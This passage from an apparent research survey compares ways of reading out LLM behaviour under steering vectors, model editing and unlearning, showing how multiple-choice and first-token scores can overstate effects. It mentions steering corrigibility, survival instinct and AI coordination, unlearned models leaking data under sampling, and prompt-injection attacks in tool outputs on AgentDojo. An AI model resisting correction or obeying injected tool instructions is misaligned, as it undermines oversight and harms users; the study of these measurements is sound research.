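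In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that the format matters. They added a CAA vector for corrigibility to Llama 2 7B Chat, told the model never to let the user change it, and asked whether it authorized a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt listed "Yes" and "No" as options A and B, the steered model chose A and authorized the change. When asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. This example has one question and one sampled reply per format, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

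Pres and colleagues proposed that tests of steering should use open-ended contexts like those in which people will use the model, consider the model's probabilities as well as its text, allow comparisons between behaviors, and include the unsteered model as a baseline. Their own test measured the likelihood the model assigned to texts that GPT-4 had written to show a behavior or its opposite. Among the quarter of the texts where the unsteered model showed the wrong preference most strongly, the corrigibility vector made the opposing texts less likely (by 0.04 on their normalized scale) but did not make the matching texts more likely (a change of −0.01). A two-option score, like any logit difference, would not show which of the two likelihoods had changed.

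The test by Pres and colleagues only partly meets the first of the criteria proposed for better practice. Llama 2 scored texts written by GPT-4, and Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's wording may differ from Llama 2's.

### Frozen settings in two formats

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested CAA on a much larger scale and separated tuning from testing more carefully. The four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, were chat or instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The seven behaviors were sycophancy (going along with the user's stated opinion), refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems.

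For each behavior, Raj divided the questions into one set for building the vector, one for choosing the settings and one for the final test. The score was the probability of the matching answer, computed over the two options alone. Raj first chose the layer where steering in both directions worked best. Among the strengths that kept losses on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, Raj then chose the one with the largest gain at that layer. All settings were fixed from then on. This produced 109 distinct settings with a nonzero strength.

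The gains held up on new questions, averaging 0.124 compared with 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings, and the two sets of gains had a rank correlation of 0.945. Raj also replaced the vectors with random directions of the same length, vectors built from randomly swapped labels, and random directions that disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did. The average effect of each control was close to zero, so general damage to the model does not explain the gains. The controls do not show whether the real vectors act on content, binding or letters.

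Gains carried over to new questions more reliably than limits on side effects did. Under the 1-point limit, only 9 of the 24 nonzero settings both kept their gain and stayed within the limit on those questions, compared with 40 of 55 under the 3-point limit and 43 of 56 under the 5-point limit. Accuracy on a separate test of arithmetic word problems fell by an average of 10.24 points under the 3-point settings, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

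The correlation of 0.945 shows that the measurement is repeatable, but because both gains are letter scores, it doesn't show that a letter score predicts what a model will write. To test whether it does, Raj used the settings chosen under the 3-point limit for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, and gave each model 24 open-ended prompts per behavior. Each model replied with steering against the behavior, without steering, and with steering towards it, all under greedy decoding. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the behavior in each reply from 0 to 4, without being told which model or condition produced it.

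| Behavior | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering against refusal reduced it, but steering towards refusal did not increase it. Steering either towards or against hallucination increased it, so a developer who used the vector to make a model more truthful would, by this measure, have made it slightly less truthful.

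Free-text replies also revealed a failure that a forced choice between two options would miss, because the model would still receive an ordinary score on every question. When steered, Llama 3.1 sometimes did not stop writing, even when Raj raised the limit to 4,096 tokens. Raj grouped the three replies to each prompt and removed the whole group if any of them failed to end, which eliminated 12 of 288 groups before grading. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, which failed on seven of its 24 refusal prompts when steered against refusal and on five of its 24 hallucination prompts when steered towards hallucination. Removing whole groups keeps the comparison between conditions fair, but it also leaves out the prompts on which steering did the most visible damage.

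In one of Raj's examples, Llama 3.1 was steered against refusal and asked how to avoid paying taxes. Its reply opened with a statement that it could not provide information on that, then listed several legal ways to reduce a tax bill. A multiple-choice question, which records a single letter, would have registered either a refusal or compliance. Raj picked the example afterwards for its contrast, so it is weak evidence of how often such mixed replies occur.

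The open-ended results are much less certain than the multiple-choice ones. Raj used only 24 prompts per behavior and did not check the judge's grades against human ones. The intended increase did not appear when replies were steered towards refusal, but the difference of 0.11 between these and unsteered replies is too small to conclude that the vector backfired.

Besides its format, the open-ended test differed in its prompts and its graded scale. Raj also added the vector at every token of a long reply, while a forced choice depends on one token. Small disturbances can build up over hundreds of tokens. This may be why hallucination increased in both directions, since the same settings also made the models worse at arithmetic.

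In another test, Raj applied the hallucination vectors, without adjustment, to 150 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, again with two options each. The scores moved in the intended direction in 7 of 8 combinations of model and direction. The vectors worked better on unfamiliar questions in the familiar format than on free text, which suggests that the format is a more likely cause of the weaker free-text results than the subject matter.

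### The case for multiple choice

Tan and colleagues agree that free text is what ultimately matters, but they used multiple choice because they considered steering difficult to measure objectively in open-ended replies, and because earlier work had found that the two generally correlate. In their prompts, A and B consistently had the two highest logits, so comparing only those two did not leave out a more likely token. They also cite earlier evidence that a reply that begins with a letter usually continues in line with it, although Wong and colleagues note that the first token and the full reply are often inconsistent. The evidence Tan and colleagues cite supports their use of multiple-choice questions, but it does not apply to prompts without options, where the reply has no letter to follow.

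Tan and colleagues cite the original CAA experiments as showing a general correlation between multiple-choice and open-ended results, while *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites them as showing limited transfer to open-ended text. Both descriptions can be true if vectors built from answer letters usually steer open-ended text in the intended direction, but less strongly than they steer multiple-choice answers.

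Comparisons between steering methods also support multiple choice. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares four ways of building a vector for Llama-2-7B-Chat. One is CAA. Another, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), uses the direction learned by a classifier that separates matching from opposite examples. The other two use the direction in which the activations, or the differences between them, vary most. Im and Li prove that adding the average difference, as CAA does, brings the opposite activations closer to the matching ones, in mean squared distance, than adding any other single vector. The proof concerns activations, so it does not guarantee that CAA changes behavior the most.

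In the multiple-choice test, CAA came first for all seven behaviors. In the open-ended test, where GPT-4 rated replies from 1 to 10, it came first for four and second to ITI for the other three. The table compares CAA and ITI. Its multiple-choice columns show the average probability of the letter matching the behavior when steering towards the behavior, minus the average when steering against it. Its open-ended columns show the same difference in GPT-4's ratings.

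| Behavior | CAA, multiple choice | ITI, multiple choice | CAA, open-ended | ITI, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 55 points | 20 points | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 61 points | 42 points | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 33 points | 17 points | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 64 points | 30 points | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 50 points | 23 points | 0.76 | 0.00 |
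| Survival instinct | 40 points | 9 points | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 36 points | 20 points | 0.44 | 2.52 |

The method that did better in multiple choice usually did better in free text too, but the exceptions are large. For corrigibility, ITI had a smaller effect than CAA in multiple choice but more than three times CAA's effect in free text.

The multiple-choice results in the table are a much poorer guide to which behaviors are easy to steer in free text. CAA had its largest effect on refusal in multiple choice, but its second smallest in free text. Its effect on one-boxing was the smallest in multiple choice and the largest in free text. Across all seven behaviors, the rank correlation between the two CAA columns is about −0.5. Seven cases are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of a positive one. Part of the mismatch may arise because Im and Li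 tuned the steering strength for each method and behavior in multiple choice, but used a fixed strength of plus or minus one in free text.

They also built new vectors for the open-ended test, from pairs in which the full text of an answer followed the question. They therefore compared methods, using each vector in the format it was built for. Raj tested whether the same vector works in both formats, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

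Hundia and colleagues asked a similar question about the choice of layer. Researchers usually find the best layer by trying many, which requires a new round of steered replies for each one. Hundia and colleagues instead ranked the layers by a discriminability index, which needs only the activations already used to build the vector. They projected the matching and opposite activations onto the steering direction and computed

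index = distance between the two averages / typical spread within each group

They tested five behaviors on Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. In multiple choice, trying only the three layers with the highest index recovered a median of 97% of the improvement at the best of 22 layers. In free text, the figure was 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens they used to build the vector. Using only the top layer was riskier, recovering 83% in multiple choice and 89% in free text with vectors averaged over whole responses, but only 33% with vectors taken from the last token.

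The rule for choosing a layer thus carried over fairly well from multiple choice to free text. But Hundia and colleagues built new vectors from full responses and recalculated the index, so the experiment does not show that the same layer is best for both.

Hundia and colleagues also projected the activations of individual answers onto the steering direction and used the sign to predict whether each answer showed the behavior. In multiple choice, the predictions were almost perfect for three behaviors, with correlations of 0.92 to 1.00 with the outcome, but close to chance for the other two. This pattern did not carry over to free text, where the results varied widely between behaviors, models and ways of building the vector. The researchers suggest that some of the apparent understanding of when steering works may come from the simplicity of multiple choice.

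Hundia and colleagues warn that strong steering often produces degenerate text, which a judge can mistake for hallucination. They therefore kept a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of 32 replies passed a fluency check. Raj removed replies that never ended but describes no fluency check, so broken text could explain some of the puzzling increase in hallucination scores under steering in both directions.

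Hundia and colleagues used this filter and averaged their vectors over whole responses. Steering then raised the hallucination score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.26 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raj had tested the same model with vectors built from letters. The contrast suggests that the problem lies more in vectors built from letters than in hallucination itself, which activations can clearly control in free text. But the comparison is not clean, because Hundia and colleagues also used stronger steering, set no limit on benchmark losses and used a different judge. A clean comparison would build vectors from letters and from full responses in the same model, then test each kind on multiple-choice and open-ended questions at matched strengths. Neither Raj, nor Im and Li, nor Hundia and colleagues ran all four combinations.

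## Scoring supplied text, the likeliest text and sampled text

When a model answers in its own words, a researcher can look at the probabilities of the first token, compute the probability of an answer written in advance, generate one answer by greedy decoding, or draw many samples and count how often a given answer appears. All four readouts depend on the same probability distribution over texts, but each measures a different part of it.

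Greedy decoding does not always produce the most likely text. Suppose a reply has a 60% chance of starting with "The" and a 40% chance of starting with "In". If "The" has ten equally likely continuations, each of those texts has a probability of 6%. If "In" has one continuation with a 90% chance, that text has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding misses this text because it starts with "The", the more likely first word.

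### The first token and the written answer

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's first token and its written answer point to different options. They gave six chat models 414 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, ten times each with the options shuffled. The first-token choice was the option letter with the highest probability at the start of the reply, even if the reply started with something else. A classifier with 99% accuracy identified the option chosen in the written reply. For the Llama 2 chat models, the two choices differed in 66.2% of cases at 7 billion parameters and 13.3% at 70 billion. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the mismatch ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for the smallest Llama.

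Many replies opened with a word such as "Sure", and others were refusals. The smallest Llama refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero, while the first-token method still assigned it a choice each time. The prompt could also easily change the first-token choice. When it contained a format example ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

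Overall accuracy can hide much of this disagreement. The largest Llama's written answer and first-token choice differed on 13.2% of MMLU questions, but their accuracies were close, at 55.6% and 53.9%. That closeness may be good enough for a leaderboard, but the disagreement on individual questions is a bigger problem for a study of an intervention, which compares answers to the same question before and after a change.

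A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found an even larger gap for Gemma 7B. It scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token, little better than guessing among four options, and 50.8% by written answer. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", which made the letter the third token. Reading that token instead made its choices slightly more stable when the researchers altered the prompts, but its written answers were still more stable. Mistral 7B's first-token and written answers differed on only 10.2% of questions and were about equally stable.

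Work since 2025 suggests that the accuracy of first-token scoring depends heavily on whether the prompt makes the model give the answer letter first. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had people read 1,000 answers from eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how well each scoring method agreed with the human readings using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 100 for perfect agreement on their scale. First-token scoring reached 94.1 when the prompt prescribed an answer format, but only 74.7 when it did not. A language model trained to extract answers from the text dropped much less, from 98.4 to 95.8.

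A reply can also begin with a valid letter that is not an answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. Its remedy is prefilling, which means writing the opening of the answer for the model so that the letter should come next.

Prefilling does not always work, and a score that compares only the valid answers does not show when it fails. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports the probability of every valid reply when models had to pick a number. When there were 30 numbers to choose from, the total probability of a valid bare number ranged from 0.211 to nearly 1 across the instruction-tuned conditions kept for analysis. For Mistral-7B-Instruct with a prefilled answer, that total was below 0.0001, so a ranking of the 30 numbers would describe replies that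 the model almost never gives.

In longer answers, the probability of the first token can be a very poor predictor of whether the answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions to math problems with different tokens. An instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters gave its most likely first token a probability of 99.5% and its twentieth most likely about one in three million, but it solved nearly the same share of problems with either.

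### Asking for a judgment or reading a probability

A researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned a rule of grammar can ask it or check whether it assigns higher probability to correct sentences. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares these approaches. In the direct method, the model receives "The keys to the cabinet" and the researcher compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. In the other method, the prompt quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to come next. To answer that question well, the model must have learned the rule and also be able to report what it would predict.

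Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series on four tasks, including 395 choices such as whether an archer released "the arrow" or "the interview". Measuring probabilities directly worked better than questioning the models, except in a few cases of predicting and comparing words. The models' answers also correlated less with the direct measurements as the task and the prompt became less like next-word prediction.

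Hu and Levy scored both methods by probability, so the difference comes from elicitation, not from sampling or a faulty parser. They conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge, and they suggest that this resembles linguists' distinction between competence and performance. The argument works well for grammar, because a model that has learned the rule should predict grammatical text. It is harder to apply to questions such as whether a model would accept being shut down, because no single pair of sentences captures that disposition. The models they tested are also old, and none was a chat model.

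### How teacher forcing forgives an early error

To score a supplied answer, researchers use teacher forcing. They score each token in turn, feeding the model the correct earlier tokens even where it would have written something else. Suppose the question is who discovered X-rays, and the reference answer, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", is three tokens long. The probabilities in this example are invented.

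| Text fed to the model | Likeliest next token | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Marie | 2% |
| The question + "Wilhelm" | Conrad | 95% |
| The question + "Wilhelm Conrad" | Röntgen | 95% |

Asked who discovered X-rays, the model incorrectly answers "Marie Curie" under greedy decoding. Under teacher forcing, the researcher counts "Marie" as an error, replaces it with "Wilhelm", and finds that the model correctly predicts the other two tokens, "Conrad" and "Röntgen". Its token accuracy is 67%, although its own answer contains no part of the right name. The two correct predictions are weak evidence that the model stores who discovered X-rays, since few other names begin with "Wilhelm Conrad".

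The probability of the whole answer is a stricter measure because it is the product of the token probabilities, 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 1.8%. Researchers often average over the tokens to avoid penalizing long answers, and the geometric mean here is 26%. A rule that every token must be the model's top choice would agree with greedy decoding, at least up to the end of the supplied answer.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much credit a model can get for facts it does not know. An unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters answered 2,000 factual questions, and a second language model judged that about a third of its answers agreed with the reference. The first model's teacher-forced token accuracy was 40.6% on the questions it got right and 37.6% on those it got wrong. The strict rule was no more useful,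 with scores of 0.5% and 0%, because the model rarely phrased even a correct answer exactly like the reference.

### Edited models under two procedures

Model editing changes a small part of a model, or adds a small module to it, so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. ROME, one of the best-known methods, comes from Meng and colleagues' work on where models recall facts. Papers on editing reported nearly perfect success rates. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used two established sets of facts and a new one, QAEdit. For QAEdit, they kept only questions that the unedited model had answered incorrectly.

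Each edit was applied separately to the original model, and the results were scored in two ways. The common procedure in editing research gives the model only the question, uses teacher forcing, scores only as many tokens as the reference answer contains, and reports the share that match. The more realistic procedure adds an instruction, lets the model generate with greedy decoding until it stops, and uses a language model to judge the reply. On QAEdit, average success was 95.6% under the first procedure and 38.9% under the second. On the two older datasets, it fell from 95.6% to 43.8% and from 96.5% to 55.7%.

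The two procedures differ in four ways, so these drops do not measure the effect of teacher forcing alone. Yang and colleagues also ran controlled comparisons for five of the methods, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. Their results, arranged in sequence, show how much each change lowers the score when added to the ones before it.

| Procedure | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
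| Common procedure | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| With an instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Free generation replaces teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A judge replaces token matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Removing teacher forcing lowered the scores of FT-M, ROME and MEMIT by 8 to 14 points, and letting the model decide when to stop lowered them by a further 17 to 23. The sizes of the two drops depend on the order of the steps, but the stopping step had an even larger effect with the bare question. There, FT-M's score did not fall when free generation replaced teacher forcing, but it then fell about 80 points when the model had to stop by itself. Edited models often gave the right answer and kept going. One kept repeating the correct name,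 while another correctly answered "April 1st" and added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

These results refute the claim that edited models reliably answer questions, because a user sees the whole reply. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that an edit changes the fact a model gives first. ROME still succeeded on 78.3% of questions when the model wrote freely and the judge saw only the opening words. GRACE failed even that test, although its scores were nearly perfect under the common procedure.

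A lenient readout can still detect a large enough failure. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to the same model, average success under the realistic procedure was about 10%. The common procedure gave averages of 37% to 49% across the three models, which were far too high but no longer close to perfect.

### From one greedy answer to many samples

Greedy decoding gives the same wrong answer about X-rays every time, even though each sample has a 1.8% chance of being the reference answer. In general, if one sample contains a given answer with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p. Samples drawn separately from the same prompt are independent, so k of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. This gives

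P(at least one hit in k samples) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In the earlier two-answer example, a logit difference of −4 gives the less likely answer a probability of p = 1.8%. The chance of sampling that answer at least once is about 17% in 10 samples and 84% in 100.

The number of samples also affects how large an intervention's effect appears. Suppose a steering vector raises p, the chance of a hit in one sample, from 0.1% to 1.8%. The greedy answer stays the same, the chance of a hit in one sample rises by 1.7 points, and the chance of at least one hit in 100 samples rises from about 10% to 84%. All three results are correct, but an abstract that reported only the last would make the effect seem much larger.

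Sampling also has settings that change p. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. With a share of 20%, this set often contains a single token, so repeated samples nearly repeat the greedy answer. A share of 95% may change very little. In the number-picking experiment of *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, it increased the distance between the models' choices and an even spread by a median of only 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

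### Two studies of unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to forget particular information while keeping its other abilities. It is a demanding test of a readout because a single leak may matter. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested the training had worked. But when Scholten and colleagues sampled its answers and looked for the relevant keywords, the upper bound on the chance of a leak exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions.

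That bound is a statistical upper limit, so the actual leak rates may be lower. For example, if 28 samples contain no leaks, the 95% upper bound is still about 10%. The bound is useful to someone who needs a guarantee, but it does not show that the model leaks in a tenth of its replies.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) sampled 200 answers per question from a model with 1 billion parameters. The questions were about 20 invented authors whom the model was supposed to forget. A language-inference model checked whether each answer leaked the correct information. The table gives the share of questions with a leak in the greedy answer, and the estimated share with at least one leak in 1, 8 or 128 samples drawn without a top-p cutoff. GradDiff, NPO and BLUR-NPO are unlearning methods. The retrained model had never seen the material to be forgotten.

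| Model | Greedy | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Retrained without the material | 8.3% | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

For the three unlearning methods, the greedy score is close to the score for one sample, so greedy decoding was a fair guide to the average reply. But sampling changed individual results in both directions. In a case that Reisizadeh and colleagues break down, 10.7% of samples leaked when the greedy answer was safe, and only 62.4% leaked when the greedy answer did, so the changes nearly cancelled. They may not cancel elsewhere. In a separate test of harmful requests, Scholten and colleagues found that sampled replies were more toxic on average than greedy ones for every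 model.

The formula for k samples applies to one question at a time, and using the average leak rate across questions gives the wrong result. If every question had NPO's average leak rate of 20.6%, eight samples would produce at least one leak for 84% of questions. The measured figure is 47.6%, because some questions produce leaks often and others hardly ever.

The retrained model is the right baseline, and it makes the results less alarming. It could only guess facts about fictional authors, yet at least one of its 128 guesses was right for 62.2% of questions. NPO's result is 12 points above that baseline, and BLUR-NPO's is 7 points below it. A new method from Reisizadeh and colleagues leaked on only 4.1% of questions in 128 samples. That is impressive for preventing disclosure, but a model that gives the right answer much less often than one that never learned it has probably learned to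 suppress it, and sampled text alone cannot show whether the information is still in the model.

### Scoring the same model before and after it writes

Comparisons between scored and generated answers often change the prompt or the model as well. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) kept the model and the factual content fixed. The models, most of them fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, predicted how shoppers would respond to things like a coupon. For the scored readout, the researchers took the probability of "YES" relative to "NO" at the first token. For the generated readout, they had the model write a rationale of two to four sentences first, then took the same probability rather than sampling a verdict.

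The scored readout ranked customers better in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, by up to 14.5 points of AUC. For one of the 12, Kraisingkorn and colleagues instead compared a number stated before the explanation with one stated after it, because OpenAI's gpt-5.5 did not reveal token probabilities. Their sign test (p ≈ 0.003) treats the 13 combinations as independent, but several share a model or a dataset, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

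The rationales seem to have lost useful information. A customer's past redemption rate was the strongest predictor for grocery coupons, but only 17% of the rationales mentioned it. In the model trained to write rationales, the rank correlation between that rate and the predictions fell from 0.72 to 0.31 after the model wrote a rationale. In another test, adding empty or neutral reasoning blocks barely changed the ranking, which suggests that the content of the rationales caused the drop.

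Generated answers were sometimes better calibrated, meaning their probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. One model's scored readout gave an average probability of 75.9% for coupon use, when the true rate was 19.9%. When the answer followed a rationale, the average was 21.3%. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, improved from 0.469 to 0.219, while AUC fell slightly from 0.697 to 0.682. But always predicting 19.9% would have given a better Brier score, about 0.159. When the model stated a percentage before any verdict, its Brier score was 0.149.

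Probabilities can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated because AUC depends only on order. Lowering every scored probability by the same amount on the logit scale would correct the average without changing the ranking, much as a new cutoff corrected the YES answers in the study by Villuri and colleagues. But choosing the size of the correction would require known outcomes. All the tasks concerned retail customers, so the advantage of scoring first may not carry over to problems that a model has to work out in steps.

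### The question behind each readout

The X-ray example gives a different result for each readout because each one answers a different question.

| Readout | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | How likely is this opening? | 2% |
| Probability of a supplied answer | How likely is this exact wording? | 1.8% |
| Teacher-forced token accuracy | How many tokens are right if someone corrects every earlier error? | 2 of 3 |
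| Greedy output | What appears if the system always takes the top token? | "Marie Curie" |
| Share of samples | How often does the answer appear at these settings? | about 1.8% |
| At least one hit in 100 samples | Can a persistent user obtain the answer? | 84% |

To show that an edit changes what people will read, researchers need to have the model generate text until it stops on its own, using the same settings those people will use. They can use supplied text to show that a layer contributes to an answer, as long as they compare that answer with an alternative that is just as easy for the model to complete once it has begun.

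## Measuring with reasoning switched on or off

Many language models can write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers can often turn this off. This elicitation choice matters in studies of interventions because, with reasoning on, an intervention can affect the answer through a long chain of thought as well as directly.

### Two routes to the answer

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards calling a tool, such as a weather service. Let L be the logit of calling the tool minus the logit of replying without it, measured after the reasoning. The total effect of steering is the sum of two parts:

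direct effect = L(original reasoning, steering on) − L(original reasoning, steering off)

effect through the text = L(steered reasoning, steering on) − L(original reasoning, steering on)

"Original reasoning" here means text the model wrote without steering. A steered model never answers after such text in ordinary use, so the researcher has to copy it into a steered run. With reasoning turned off, steering can only affect the answer directly, though the size of this effect may differ from the direct effect with reasoning on.

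Reasoning can change how much steering affects the model's decision. Suppose that without reasoning, steering raises L from −2 to −1, so the model still does not call the tool. With reasoning, the same steering may lead the model to write early on that "this tool might work", and the arguments that follow may raise L to +3, amplifying the effect. But the model may instead conclude, with or without steering, that no tool fits the request. Steering then raises L from −6 to −5, which does not change the decision, so a flip rate does not capture it. The model may also begin to argue for the tool, notice its mistake and bring L back to −2, which cancels the effect of steering.

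### Steering the prompt, the reasoning or every token

A steering vector added only to the prompt can affect everything the model writes, because the attention blocks carry information from the prompt to every later token. If the researcher steers only the reasoning, the model processes the question normally, but the answer depends on both the words of the reasoning and the altered activations stored at their positions. To test the effect of the words alone, the researcher has to copy them into a new run without steering. Steering every token combines all these influences, and longer outputs also receive more steering.

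Where steering is applied can even reverse its effect. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors that make an assistant more or less willing to rely on claims it cannot check. They tested the vectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide malicious instructions in tool outputs. Without steering, 14.3% of the attacks on Qwen3.5-9B succeeded. Steering against trust in both the user's messages and the tool outputs lowered the rate to 1.1%, but steering against trust in the user's messages alone raised it to 21.2%, perhaps because a model that trusts the user less relies more on its tools.

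They also trained separate vectors for the user's messages and for the assistant's reply. Both kinds changed how trusting the replies were, but their directions were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.06 and 0.17 (1 would mean the same direction). So a vector that works on the prompt may not be the right one to add to the reasoning.

### Tool calls with and without thinking

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether a model's choice to call a tool is already fixed before it starts to reason. They steered every token and compared the results with reasoning on and off, mainly in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two benchmarks. When2Call contains requests for which the right move may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for more information or decline. The other, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL),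 mixes requests that the available tools can handle with requests that they cannot.

They first trained a probe to predict, from the activations just before the first reasoning token, whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 at the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning agreed with its prediction at the end in more than 80% of cases. The outcome is therefore often predictable before the reasoning starts. But the prompt lists the available tools, and sometimes there are none, so the probe might be detecting how well the tools fit the request rather than a decision the model has already made.

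To test for a causal role, Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector from activations at the same position:

v = average activation before tool calls − average activation before other replies

h′ = h + α · v

They added it at one layer, to every token of the prompt and the output. A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. They tested each direction on 100 new cases in which the unsteered model had done the opposite. These are the flip rates for Qwen3-4B at a strength of 12.

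| Benchmark | Direction of steering | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call | Away from the tool | 49% | 18% |
| When2Call | Towards the tool | 62% | 29% |
| BFCL | Away from the tool | 26% | 20% |
| BFCL | Towards the tool | 53% | 27% |

The difference in the third row is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The other three are much too large for that. (A separate breakdown in the paper lists 45 flips, not 49, for the first row, which would not change this conclusion.) The gap also depends on steering strength. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered towards the tool on When2Call at a strength of 4, the flip rates were 16% with thinking and 14% without. At a strength of 8, they were 38% and 18%.

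Reasoning may have amplified the effect of steering, but it also exposed the model to more steering. In the When2Call cases where steering produced a tool call, the reasoning averaged 735 tokens, and the model received the vector at each of them before it chose. With thinking off, the model doesn't generate these tokens. The higher flip rates with thinking on could therefore come from the arguments in the reasoning, from the hundreds of additional steered tokens, or from both.

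The study does not control for this. Esakkiraja and colleagues tried a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it changed no decisions, so general damage to the model or random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the result. But an irrelevant vector may have no effect however often it is added, so this control cannot show what many additions of the relevant vector do. They also built the relevant vector from activations recorded just before the model began to reason, so it may work better with reasoning on. A cleaner comparison would steer only the prompt in both modes, or copy the steered reasoning into an unsteered run.

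The lengths of the reasoning texts do not settle the matter either. On When2Call, the same model's unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens in cases where steering towards the tool succeeded and 158 where it failed. Longer reasoning gives the steering vector more opportunities to act, but a model may also reason longer about close decisions, which would be easier to flip in any mode.

The texts at least show what amplification might look like. A user asked the model to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play the song. With steering, it reasoned that because the tool concerned audio, it should set the volume to 100. Two language models categorized how the steered responses differed from the originals. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those 58, the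 category was invented support, such as made-up parameter values or wishes the user had not expressed.

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the model often rationalizes an action it has already encoded. Their flip rates are hard to reconcile with the stronger reading, that the early activations fix the decision and the reasoning only justifies it. The vector v is the full average distance between the two groups, so a strength of 12 moves the activations by twelve times that distance. If the direction carried a finished decision, a push that large should have flipped most answers with thinking off, but it flipped only 18% to 29%. Something during the reasoning, whether in the words or in the steered activations behind them, seems to matter a good deal.

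### Fear, gambling and the shape of the baseline

Another comparison, with emotions instead of tools, also found that steering had more influence when the model reasoned. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered models a choice between a sure sum S and a gamble that paid G with probability p. They steered some runs with a vector for fear or anger, and modeled the chance of choosing the gamble as

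P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(τ · D + b))), where D = p · G − S

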